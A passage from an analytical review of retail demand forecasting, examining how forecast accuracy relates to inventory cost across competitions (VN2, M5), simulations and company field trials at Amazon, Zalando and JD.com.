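Stocking two units costs the least, and the store would choose two for any forecast between about 0.74 and 1.40 units a week, so forecasts of 0.8 and 1.3 lead to the same stock. For a product that sells 100 units a week, the same rule gives a stock of 110 units if the forecast is correct and 99 if the forecast is 90, so a forecast that is 10% too low makes the stock 10% too low.

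Longer delivery times make accuracy matter more. Suppose that daily sales vary by about one unit around their average, and a forecast puts the average 0.2 too low. The root mean squared error for a single day is only 1.02 instead of 1.00. Over 28 days, the random variation partly cancels out and comes to 5.3 units, but the 0.2 error repeats every day and adds up to 5.6. The typical error in the total is then 7.7 units instead of 5.3. Common formulas for safety stock, the margin a store holds against forecast error, multiply the error for one period by the square root of the number of periods. As Szabłowski also points out, this understates the margin needed when errors persist.

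A store also needs more than an accurate forecast of average sales. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues argue in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that setting safety stock requires methods that estimate the upper end of the sales distribution. Two methods with the same RMSSE can give different estimates of how often a product sells three units in a week, and so lead to different orders.

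### Packs of eight

Stores usually have to order in whole packs, so different forecasts can lead to the same order. Kolassa gives the example of a product that sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6. But if the store has no stock and can only order packs of 8, it orders one pack with either forecast. If it has 6 units on hand, it orders nothing with either.

Kolassa backs the example with data on 929 products at a European retailer. Only 168 (18%) come in packs of one. The most common pack size is 12, with 381 products, and just over half of the products come in packs of 12 or more. He also used six simple methods to compute the 97.5th percentile of daily sales for the Walmart product-store series. Depending on the method, 88% to 97% of these percentiles were at most 12 units. One pack of 12 would therefore cover even a very busy day for most series, whichever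 method the store used. However, the pack sizes and the sales come from different retailers, and an order often has to cover several days.

Even when a store orders in packs, a lasting forecast error affects stock more than the example suggests. If the store sells exactly 3 units a week, receives orders at once, and orders a pack whenever stock is below the forecast, it buys three packs every eight weeks with either forecast. It buys some of them earlier with the forecast of 6. After each weekly decision, it holds an average of 9.5 units with the forecast of 6 and 7.5 with the forecast of 4. If it could order single units, it would hold 6 and 4. The higher forecast adds two units in both cases, which is 50% more stock with single units and 27% more with packs.

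Kolassa makes an exception for promotions, because a promoted product can sell many packs in a week. Customers are also more annoyed when a promoted product is out of stock, and leftover promotional stock can fill shelves for a long time. Machine-learning models have their clearest advantage over exponential smoothing during promotions, so improvements in accuracy and inventory should occur in the same weeks.

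### The VN2 challenge

VN2 tested the whole process from sales history to order. The data cover 599 store-product pairs (297 products in 67 stores) over 157 weeks, from April 2021 to April 2024. Average sales range from about 0.3 to 99 units a week, and 43% of the weekly figures are zero.

Unlike VN1, the contest supplied stock records. About 10.6% of the weekly observations are marked as out of stock. Recorded sales in those weeks are always zero, and they account for roughly a quarter of all zeros. Szabłowski treated these weeks as missing, both in the sales his model learned to predict and in the lags and averages it used as inputs. Counting them as zero sales would tend to lower the forecasts. For example, a product that sells 5 units a week when in stock, but is out of stock one week in ten, has average recorded sales of 4.5.

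Treating out-of-stock weeks as missing does not correct for partial stockouts. Every week marked as out of stock has zero sales, so a week in which the product sold out on Thursday must count as in stock, and its recorded sales are lower than demand. Szabłowski suggests, as a possible improvement, using models that estimate the hidden demand.

His forecasts came from CatBoost, trained on all 599 series together, with a separate model for each of the three weeks ahead. He divided each series by its estimated yearly sales so that fast sellers would not dominate the training, and gave each year of data half the weight of the year after it. The calendar week was the most important input for all three models. He also gave the models codes for the product, the store and the product-store combination, which he says improved his score but would work poorly for new products. Iyer and Dabbeeru's results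 with LightGBM support the same conclusion.

The ordering rule is short. It subtracts the forecast sales for the next two weeks from the stock on hand and on its way, then orders enough to reach the target

$$B = \hat D + 0.967\,\varphi\sqrt{\hat D}$$

where $\hat D$ is the forecast for the third week and 0.967 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the 83rd percentile of a normal distribution. The factor $\varphi$ scales the safety margin, and Szabłowski chose the value that gave the lowest cost on a held-back period. If the forecast is 4, $\varphi$ is 1 and the store expects to have 3 units left, the target is 5.9 and the order is 3 units.

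The rule handles the slowest sellers badly because forecasts are rounded to whole units first. A forecast of 0.4 becomes zero, which makes the safety margin and the stock target zero too. For a product that sells an average of 0.4 units a week at random, an empty shelf costs 0.40 a week, while keeping one unit in stock costs about 0.20. A model that predicted the probability of each possible number of sales would avoid this problem.

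Szabłowski's total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark of €4,334. The benchmark forecast sales with a seasonally weighted 13-week moving average and ordered enough to cover four weeks. He doesn't report other entrants' costs, so it's unclear how many of them beat the benchmark or by how much he won. The test was also short, since orders could affect sales only from the third week to the eighth.

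The 13.2% difference comes from both a better forecast and a better ordering rule. The benchmark's target is four weeks of sales: three to cover demand through the end of the week that the order serves, and one as a safety margin. A product that sells 64 times as fast as another therefore gets 64 times the margin, although its random variation is typically only about 8 times as large. The winner's square-root rule gives it 8 times the margin. Running the moving average through the winner's ordering rule would show how much the CatBoost forecasts contributed, but Szabłowski does not report that test. VN2 scored only cost, so there is no accuracy ranking to compare with the cost ranking.

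### Rankings by accuracy and by cost

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) ranked seven methods on the M5 data by forecast accuracy and by inventory cost. They used one food department in the Californian stores and forecast 28 days, one day ahead at a time. They fitted the classical methods to each series separately and trained the others on all the series together. Each leftover unit cost 1, and each missed sale cost 2, 5 or 10. The temporal CNN in the table is a neural network that applies the same filters along the whole sales history.

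| Method | RMSE | Cost per day, missed sale = 2 | Missed sale = 5 | Missed sale = 10 | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 | 62.0% |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 | 63.2% |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 | 60.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.296 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 | 60.5% |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 7.722 | 57.2% |
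| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 | 58.3% |
| Repeating the last day's sales | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 | 53.4% |

The methods ranked in nearly the same order by forecast error and by inventory cost. The LSTM and the temporal CNN swapped places when a missed sale cost 5 or 10, and exponential smoothing always cost slightly less than ARIMA despite its larger error. XGBoost's error was 14% lower than exponential smoothing's, and its cost was 8% lower when a missed sale cost 5.

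The design of the simulation makes this agreement almost inevitable. Marik and colleagues set each order equal to the forecast, with no safety margin, and did not carry unsold units over to the next day. Each day's cost is then

$$\text{cost} = |y-\hat y| + (b-1)\times \text{missed sales}$$

where $y$ is demand, $\hat y$ the forecast and $b$ the cost of a missed sale. This is the absolute error with an extra penalty for forecasts that are too low. The temporal CNN's small lead comes from forecasting high. Its errors and costs imply that its forecasts were about 0.10 units a day too high on average, or 6% of demand, compared with 0.01 for the LSTM.

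When a missed sale costs five times as much as a leftover unit, the target is again the 83rd percentile of demand, yet the best method met only 63% of demand. A real store with these costs would order more. Adding a safety margin would have lowered the cost of every method and might have changed the differences between them. Marik and colleagues also describe a simulation in which a distribution centre supplies the stores, but they give no figures for it.

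With a more realistic ordering policy, the link between accuracy and cost becomes weaker. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) reports simulations on the M5 data that used quantile forecasts and counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. The simulations varied the settings of an order-up-to policy, which at each review orders enough to bring stock up to a target. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was about equal to or higher than the cost of losing a sale. When losing a sale cost more, the method with the lowest inventory cost was not always the most accurate one, especially for intermittent products and for short delivery times and review periods.

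The table for the product that sells one unit a week suggests why. When periods are short and sales are rare, stock targets are small whole numbers, so different forecasts often lead to the same stock. A high cost of lost sales moves the target towards the upper end of the demand distribution, which average error measures poorly, and makes forecasting too low much more expensive than forecasting too high. Shops usually want to avoid empty shelves, so accuracy is a weak guide to cost for many of their slow sellers.

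The link between forecast accuracy and inventory cost is even weaker for simulated spare parts. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* simulated trucks whose parts wear out and break, generating three years of daily demand for parts in 48 scenarios. Seven methods trained on the first two years and forecast the third. The costs include holding stock, ordinary and rush orders, transport, and a penalty for poor service.

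| Method | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Total cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.43 | 0.59 | 750 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.60 | 820 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 0.64 | 840 |
| SBA | 0.51 | 0.66 | 780 |
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 0.67 | 740 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 0.68 | 750 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 0.73 | 780 |

Inventory cost was lowest with Croston's method, although its absolute error was about a fifth higher than XGBoost's. XGBoost led to costs 11% higher than Croston's method and 9% higher than the random forest, which was as accurate as XGBoost. Within single scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for absolute error and −0.06 for RMSE, which is close to no relation. The researchers had tuned every method to minimise absolute error, which favours low forecasts when demand is sparse. Low forecasts lead to rush orders and poor service.

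### Choosing forecasts by their cost

If accuracy is a poor guide to cost, a company can choose or adjust its forecasts by cost instead. Chin and colleagues show how much the two can diverge within a single method. They multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 spare parts by factors from 0.5 to 2 and simulated a year of stock. The absolute error was lowest with a factor of 0.75, but the forecasts were roughly unbiased only with a factor of 1.39, so the most accurate version predicted little more than half of actual demand. Stock based on that version fully met demand in 58.5% of the months with any demand, compared with 67.7% for the unbiased version. However, the unbiased version needed 76% more stock by value than TimesFM's unadjusted forecasts.

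Chin and colleagues also corrected the cause of low forecasts in Chronos-2, a pretrained model that rescales each series by its average before forecasting. Months with no demand pull that average down, so they used the average of only the months with demand. The forecast error rose by 14%, from 0.831 to 0.948, but the share of demand months fully served rose from 77.5% to 92.0%, and the share of complete customer orders filled rose from 54% to 63%. This result may not transfer to shops, because accuracy and service rose or fell together on their monthly Walmart data.

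Other researchers include stock outcomes when tuning their forecasts. In *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) choose a model's settings to minimise a single cost that reflects both unmet demand and excess stock. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) average several forecasts of the full demand distribution, using weights that balance statistical accuracy against several stock measures. The manager then chooses among the best compromises. On Walmart's sales and the Royal Air Force's spare parts, this method gave more balanced results than single models, plain averages or weights that optimise only one aim.

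These adjustments work with classical methods as well as machine learning, so a comparison that tunes only the machine-learning model for cost has the same unequal tuning as many accuracy tests.

### Earlier claims of large savings

The M5 organisers cited earlier research to support the claim that small gains in accuracy reduce stock considerably. Kolassa examined three of the studies and found that none applies to daily ordering in a shop. One used the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company. Another covered aircraft spare parts, which are typically much more expensive than groceries and do not come in multi-unit packs. The third assumed values that are very unrealistic for retail.

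These objections limit the claim but do not refute it. Monthly company totals are large, so an error of a few percent is many units, and pack sizes hardly matter. A retailer's distribution centre orders for many stores at once, so it is more like the pharmaceutical company than a shop shelf. M5's winner also had his largest gains in totals for stores, departments and the whole company. Together, these points suggest that better forecasts would save more stock in warehouses than in individual stores, but the M5 simulations described here include no figures for warehouses.

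Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2018), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, criticised forecasting competitions for measuring only accuracy and bias, and used monthly series from the M3 competition to test how forecasting methods perform in stock control. Testing stock control suits the question better than measuring forecast error, but M3 also lacks daily sales of single products in single stores.

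### What the simulations assume

Every simulation on the M5 data treats recorded sales as demand. The simulated store can therefore repeat past shortages at no cost, which favours methods that forecast too low. The simulations also leave out customers who switch to another brand when a product is out of stock. Switching would reduce the loss from a shortage and raise sales of the substitute.

The simulations make supply simpler than it is in practice. In VN2, every delivery arrived on time, suppliers never ran short, and unsold goods never spoiled. The simulation of truck parts gives all parts the same price, weight, starting stock and delivery time. Kolassa notes that most research on retail stock control makes ad hoc assumptions about pack sizes, delivery days and how long before each delivery the store must order, and he calls for simulations based on real figures. The simulations also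 assume that stores place every order as computed, but staff in real stores may change orders. Only field trials of ordering systems can capture the effect of those changes.

The costs are assumptions as well. Szabłowski notes that companies rarely observe the cost of a missed sale directly, and that it can differ for each product and store. If a missed sale in VN2 had cost 0.4 instead of 1.0, the target would have been the 67th percentile, and the store should have stocked one unit instead of two of the product that sells once a week. The assumed cost can also change which method is best. In the simulation by Marik and colleagues, the LSTM had the lowest cost when a missed sale cost 2, and the temporal CNN did when it cost 5 or 10.

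## Reports and field trials from companies in operation

Companies that run forecasting systems can observe what simulations leave out, such as late deliveries and staff who change orders. Amazon, Zalando and JD.com have published results for systems that forecast a million or more products. Most of these results compare a new machine-learning system with an older one, so they provide little evidence about classical methods.

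### Amazon's move from textbook methods to neural networks

In 2008 Amazon forecast demand with standard textbook methods, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*. These worked for products with predictable sales but not for new or highly seasonal ones. Staff added separate components for seasons, price changes and the range of likely demand, and the system became very hard to maintain. Amazon then trained a single random forest on many products, with inputs such as past sales, product category and page views. It could then use the launches of earlier laptops to forecast demand for a new one.

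Neural networks did not beat the forest at first. The versions that interns built in the summers of 2014 and 2015 were no more accurate. The team succeeded when it trained a network to minimise the measure it used to judge forecasts, the quantile loss:

$$L_q(y,\hat y) = q\,\max(y-\hat y,\,0) + (1-q)\,\max(\hat y-y,\,0)$$

Here $y$ is demand, $\hat y$ is the forecast and $q$ is the chosen percentile. When $q$ is 0.9, each unit the forecast falls short of demand counts 0.9 and each unit it exceeds demand counts 0.1, so the best forecast is the level that demand stays below 90% of the time (P90). P50 is the median.

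Amazon Science credits the new network with a "15-fold improvement in forecast accuracy" but gives no error measure or benchmark. The figure cannot apply to a typical single product, because most of the error at that level comes from random variation in sales, which no method can predict.

Amazon researchers also developed DeepAR, which can forecast items with little or no history because it learns from similar products. Their later papers compare neural networks with one another. *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* (Wolff, Olivares and colleagues, 2024) describes SPADE, a network trained on hundreds of millions of series and tested on past data from 2023 against two of Amazon's production networks, MQCNN and its successor MQTransformer. MQTransformer's overall P50 error was 16% lower than MQCNN's, and SPADE's was only 1% lower than MQTransformer's.

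SPADE's larger gain came after promotions. MQTransformer carried high promotional sales forward into ordinary weeks, as exponential smoothing does. SPADE removes promotion periods from the history before forecasting normal sales, and forecasts the peaks separately. This cut the P50 error by 30% on the series most affected by promotions and holidays.

In *SPADE-S*, Wolff, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted the network to sparse sales. They tested it on three historical datasets, the largest with about 700 million series, 64% of which had no sales in the previous year. The table shows the results for about three million daily series of products in individual stores. A negative figure means a lower error than the benchmark, MQTransformer.

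| Units sold in the past year | Share of series | Change in P50 error | Change in P90 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.94% | −3.28% |
| 366 to 10,000 | 11.8% | −2.99% | −6.10% |
| 53 to 365 | 29.3% | −1.03% | −2.52% |
| 3 to 52 | 43.4% | −0.01% | −0.51% |
| 1 or 2 | 5.7% | −0.01% | −1.03% |
| 0 | 9.6% | −0.45% | +0.27% |
| All | 100% | −1.95% | −4.28% |

Nearly all of the gain came from products that sell more than once a week. For the other 59% of series, years of work on neural networks had almost no effect on the P50 error. Median daily demand for these products is zero, which leaves little to improve. Both papers compare only Amazon's own networks, so neither shows how SBA or exponential smoothing would perform on the same series.

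In June 2025 Amazon announced a new forecasting model that was already in use in the US, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. The company reported that its long-term national forecasts for deal events had improved by 10%, and its regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20%. The announcement gives no error measure, benchmark or test period, so these figures are weak evidence.

### Zalando's forecasts for pricing

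Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, buys much of its stock before the season and can't reorder it, so it uses forecasts mainly to set discounts. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes the neural network that Zalando has used in various versions since 2019. The network forecasts weekly demand for up to a million articles in 14 countries, over the next 26 weeks and at 15 discount levels, or about 5.5 billion figures per run.

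Zalando also corrects its sales records for stockouts. If two sizes that usually make up 40% of a shirt's sales are out of stock in a week when the other sizes sell 30 shirts, the estimated demand is 30/0.6, or 50 shirts. The correction is possible because Zalando forecasts each article across all its sizes, not each SKU separately.

Kunz and colleagues compared four methods on past data, forecasting ten weeks of German clothing sales in 2022 one week ahead. The first error column gives more weight to expensive articles.

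| Method | Price-weighted error | RMSE | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating last week's sales | 0.603 | 11.75 | 8% too high |
| DeepAR | 0.593 | 12.44 | 9% too high |
| LightGBM | 0.489 | 9.74 | 30% too high |
| Zalando's network | 0.449 | 9.59 | 5% too low |

Zalando's network had an error 8% lower than LightGBM's on the weighted measure but only 2% lower in RMSE. LightGBM's bias of 30% suggests a problem in its set-up, so the network's lead might be smaller against a better-prepared version. The only simple benchmark, which repeats last week's sales, did well in ordinary weeks but badly during the end-of-season sale, when its error was 0.877 and the network's was 0.491. Exponential smoothing would have been a stronger classical test, but Kunz and colleagues did not include it. They acknowledge that a small share of articles largely determines their error measure, and that it doesn't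 adequately cover most articles, which have low, sparse demand.

They also trained the network on samples of the assortment and tested each version on about 760,000 articles. The network needed between 0.2% and 6.6% of the assortment, depending on the start date, to beat a forecast that repeats the last value. On two of the three dates, the error kept falling steadily as the training set grew. In the Southeast European study, by contrast, training trees on a whole category instead of one product group did not improve the forecasts. A network with 53 million weights may need far more series than trees do before extra data stop helping.

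### The JD.com field experiment

The Chinese online retailer JD.com ran the most informative published trial. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the order quantity directly from sales history, delivery times and product information. They trained it on the orders that would have been cheapest on each past occasion, given the sales and deliveries that followed.

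In the trial, holding a unit cost 12 per day and being a unit short cost 88 per day. If the next delivery comes ten days after this one, a unit wanted on the tenth day would spend nine days in the warehouse, at a cost of 108. Making the customer wait a day for the next delivery costs only 88, so the order should not include that unit. For a unit wanted on the ninth day, holding costs 96 and waiting costs 176, so the order should include it. The ideal order therefore covers nine days of demand, less any leftover stock. The network learned to approximate such orders using only information available when the order was placed.

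From 30 March to 30 April 2020, the network set the orders for 1,052 products in up to 12 distribution centres, a total of 6,097 product-warehouse pairs. JD.com's existing system ordered the remaining products in the same categories (tea sets, and baking and cooking supplies). The assignment was not random, because the company's marketing and retail teams had volunteered the products. Qi and colleagues therefore selected an equal number of the remaining pairs, with similar demand and delivery times, as a control group. They also compared both groups' results with those from the month before the trial.

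| Average per product-warehouse pair | Network group, month before | Network group, trial | Control group, month before | Control group, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cost | 688 | 598 | 787 | 810 |
| Stockout cost | 881 | 496 | 888 | 1,028 |
| Total cost | 1,569 | 1,095 | 1,674 | 1,837 |
| Stock, in days of demand | 16.4 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 20.4 |
| Share of days out of stock | 24% | 17% | 22% | 26% |

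During the trial, the network group's total cost was 40% lower than the control group's, and its products were out of stock on 17% of days instead of 26%. Holding cost and stockouts both fell, so the network did not simply reduce one by increasing the other. The saving is 637 per pair after subtracting the differences that existed before the trial. About a quarter of it (163) comes from a rise in the control group's cost. Qi and colleagues suggest that China's economic recovery that spring raised demand. If so, the saving depends on the assumption that the recovery would have affected the volunteered products in the same way.

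JD.com's existing system already used machine-learning forecasts, which a separate step turned into orders. The trial replaced both steps at once, so we can't tell from it how much a better forecast contributed. It also involved no classical forecaster.

Qi and colleagues did include simple methods when they replayed past orders for 24,333 food products. Costs are per product over 30 days.

| Ordering method | Total cost |
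|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of demand and deliveries | 3,059 |
| Neural network that sets the order directly | 3,767 |
| LightGBM that sets the order directly | 3,977 |
| Neural forecasts with a separate ordering step (two versions) | 4,157 and 4,207 |
| Stock target from the last 180 days of sales (two versions) | 4,476 and 4,532 |

Using neural forecasts with a separate ordering step cost 7% less than using the better of the two targets based on recent average sales. Setting the order directly with a similar network saved another 9%, so slightly more than half of the total gain came from changing how JD.com made the order. LightGBM also cost less than neural forecasts with a separate ordering step, so the way of ordering mattered more than the type of model.

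### Later trials and the biases of their designs

JD.com tested another ordering network in September 2025, on 331 snack products and 3,899 product-warehouse pairs. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (*ORPR*, 2025) trained it to imitate orders from an optimisation model, then refined it by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Holding cost was 30% lower than under JD.com's current system, stock was lower by 5.3 days of demand, and the in-stock rate was 2.3% higher.

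Trials at another large online retailer had more mixed results. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three trials, lasting several months and involving thousands of products, that compared learned ordering policies with an order-up-to (base-stock) policy. One learned policy cut stock by 15.2% with no clear change in the reward it was trained to increase. In the other two trials, the reward rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, but stock also rose, by 11.1% and 3.3%. Alibaba now uses a learned ordering policy across its whole Tmall platform. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that this policy performed better when they constrained it with classical ideas such as the base-stock target.

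To test forecasting alone, a company would keep the ordering rule fixed and use different forecasters for different products. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows that even this design can mislead when products share limited capacity. Suppose two products each have demand for 60 units and share a warehouse with room for 100. The old forecaster leads to orders of 40 units per product, and the new one to orders of 60. If only one product gets the new forecaster, it sells 60 units and the other sells 40, an apparent gain of 20. If both get it, there is room for only 50 units of each, so the real gain is 10 per product.

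Switching all products back and forth between the forecasters understates the gain, because stock ordered under one forecaster is still on the shelf when the other takes over. Randomising over both products and periods is less biased than randomising over products alone. JD.com assigned its 2020 trial by product and warehouse, so its gains may be overstated if the products competed for space.

Companies can avoid this problem by running a new forecaster alongside the live system without letting it place orders. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a parallel run at JD.com, which needs more than 100 million forecasts a day. Accuracy was about 18% higher for national sales and 19% higher for distribution centres than with the company's original production neural network. This comparison had no classical benchmark either. An 18% gain in accuracy is not necessarily an 18% cut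 in error. If accuracy means 100% minus the percentage error, a rise from 40% to 47% is a gain of about 18%, but the error falls only from 60% to 53%, a cut of about 12%.

Running two forecasting systems in parallel still favours the one that places the orders, because sales cannot exceed what that system stocked. If a new model correctly forecasts demand above that level, its forecast is counted as an error.

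### Why some retailers keep simpler methods

Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2022), in *Retail forecasting*, end their review of the research with company practice and the barriers to improving it. One difficulty is scale. In an example from Fildes's slides on the subject, a chain with 50,000 products in 400 stores needs 20 million forecasts a day.

Computing cost is a minor obstacle for a firm like Zalando, which trains its network in about 45 hours for about $275. Weekly retraining would cost about $14,000 a year. Amazon's networks need much more computing. Training and forecasting with SPADE, for example, took about 20 hours on 320 graphics processors. Staff are probably the larger expense. Amazon's forecasting team started with ten people, none of them scientists, and grew to almost 200.

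Upkeep can also be a reason to abandon classical methods. Exponential smoothing alone needs little maintenance, but Amazon's version took a lot of work to maintain once staff had added components for every case it handled badly. A single neural network later replaced a dozen of Amazon's older systems. A small retailer with steady sales and few promotions has less need for such additions, so it has less to gain from switching to a neural network.

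Planners also need to understand a forecast before they will order by it. They can check an exponential smoothing forecast with a calculator, but not the output of a network with millions of weights. Some companies design their networks so that planners can make sense of the results. JD.com's ordering network outputs its forecasts of demand and delivery time along with each order quantity, so that staff can trace the cause of an odd order. Zalando built its network so that a larger discount never lowers the demand forecast. Past data can suggest that discounts reduce demand, because retailers often discount products that sell badly.

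When planners don't trust a forecast, they change it by hand. SPADE reports that errors during and after promotions often make manual changes necessary, which weakens the link between the forecast and the order. TimeHF 2.0 instead lets business teams describe a coming campaign in ordinary language, and the model uses the description as an input. A company that expects many manual changes should compare forecasts both before and after the changes, because planners may correct a simple method's worst errors during promotions.

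### Successes are more likely to reach print

Company employees wrote or co-wrote nearly all of these reports. A firm that tests a neural network, finds it no better than exponential smoothing and keeps the old method has little reason to publish. Amazon's unsuccessful networks of 2014 and 2015 appear in the company's history only as a step towards later success. The published gains are therefore probably larger than a typical company would get, although the three trials with mixed results show that less favourable findings are sometimes published.

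The data are also private, so outsiders can't add a missing benchmark, as Kolassa could with the M5 data. Gains over successive in-house systems don't establish a gain over classical methods unless someone compared the first system with a classical method. Amazon's papers report gains of 16% and 1% over earlier networks, but give no comparable figure for the step from textbook methods to the random forest or from the forest to the networks.

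The companies' own decisions are some evidence that machine learning works at their scale. Amazon kept its random forest while the early networks were no better, so it did not adopt new methods just because they were new. Its researchers could settle much of the remaining question by running SBA on Amazon's three million store-level series. SBA took 14 seconds for the 3,300 Greek products, so this would take only hours on a single server.
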